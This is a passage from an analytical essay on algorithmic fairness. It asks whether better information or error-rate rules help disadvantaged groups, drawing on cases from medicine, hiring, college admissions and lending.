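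The gain came from predicting a different target and reading the same X-rays in more detail. Like a credit record marked only good or poor, the standard grade left out information that mattered more for one group. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, and reported pain is subjective. Pierson and colleagues suggest that better measures of severity could give underserved patients fairer access to knee replacements, but they worked with existing records, so they didn't observe whether doctors would change whom they operate on.

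### Which cases test the 2016 argument

In each case, the effect of adding or dropping information depended on what the decision maker would otherwise use. Employers who could not see criminal records relied on race. Without test scores, Dartmouth's admissions officers relied on transcripts, which they could read more easily if they knew the school. Without race, the creatinine equation used a single average that fitted neither group. Cystatin C and test scores were useful because they provided information about individuals that these substitutes could not.

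The cases differ on whether better information increases the number of people accepted from a disadvantaged group. Blattner and Nelson's simulation raises minority approvals by eight points, while the retailer's test left minority hiring unchanged. One difference is that the simulation makes scores more precise only for the group whose scores are noisy. More precise scores are more spread out, and because lenders approve fewer than half of minority applicants, the wider spread puts more of them above the cutoff. In the retailer's test, managers got more information about every applicant, and the number of jobs was limited, so one group could gain jobs only if another lost them.

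The evidence on withholding information is also mixed. Making test scores optional harmed some disadvantaged students and helped others, and the Texas simulations show that a barrier can reverse the result.

These studies do not directly test the claim that equal opportunity or equalised odds gives decision makers a reason to look for better features, because the retailer, colleges and lenders did not have to equalise error rates. Dartmouth's case suggests that some institutions seek better information for their own reasons, as the lender would if rent records cost less than $20,000.

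The kidney equations come closest to the mechanism Hardt, Price and Srebro had in mind. Once doctors decided to stop using race, the existing marker left a larger difference between the groups, so a second marker became more valuable. But the pressure came from a ban on one input rather than a limit on unequal errors, and the hospitals were adopting a professional standard, not deciding as firms whether a purchase would pay for itself.

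A proper test would compare similar lenders, only some of which are subject to an error-rate rule. Researchers would need to see how much each lender spends on new information about the badly predicted group, and whether any stop serving that group. They would also need outcomes for a random sample of refused applicants. New Jersey's rule on less discriminatory alternatives could offer a partial test if it survives in court, because it applies in one state and gives lenders a reason to look for such alternatives. But it doesn't limit gaps in error rates, so a lender could comply without calculating those gaps.
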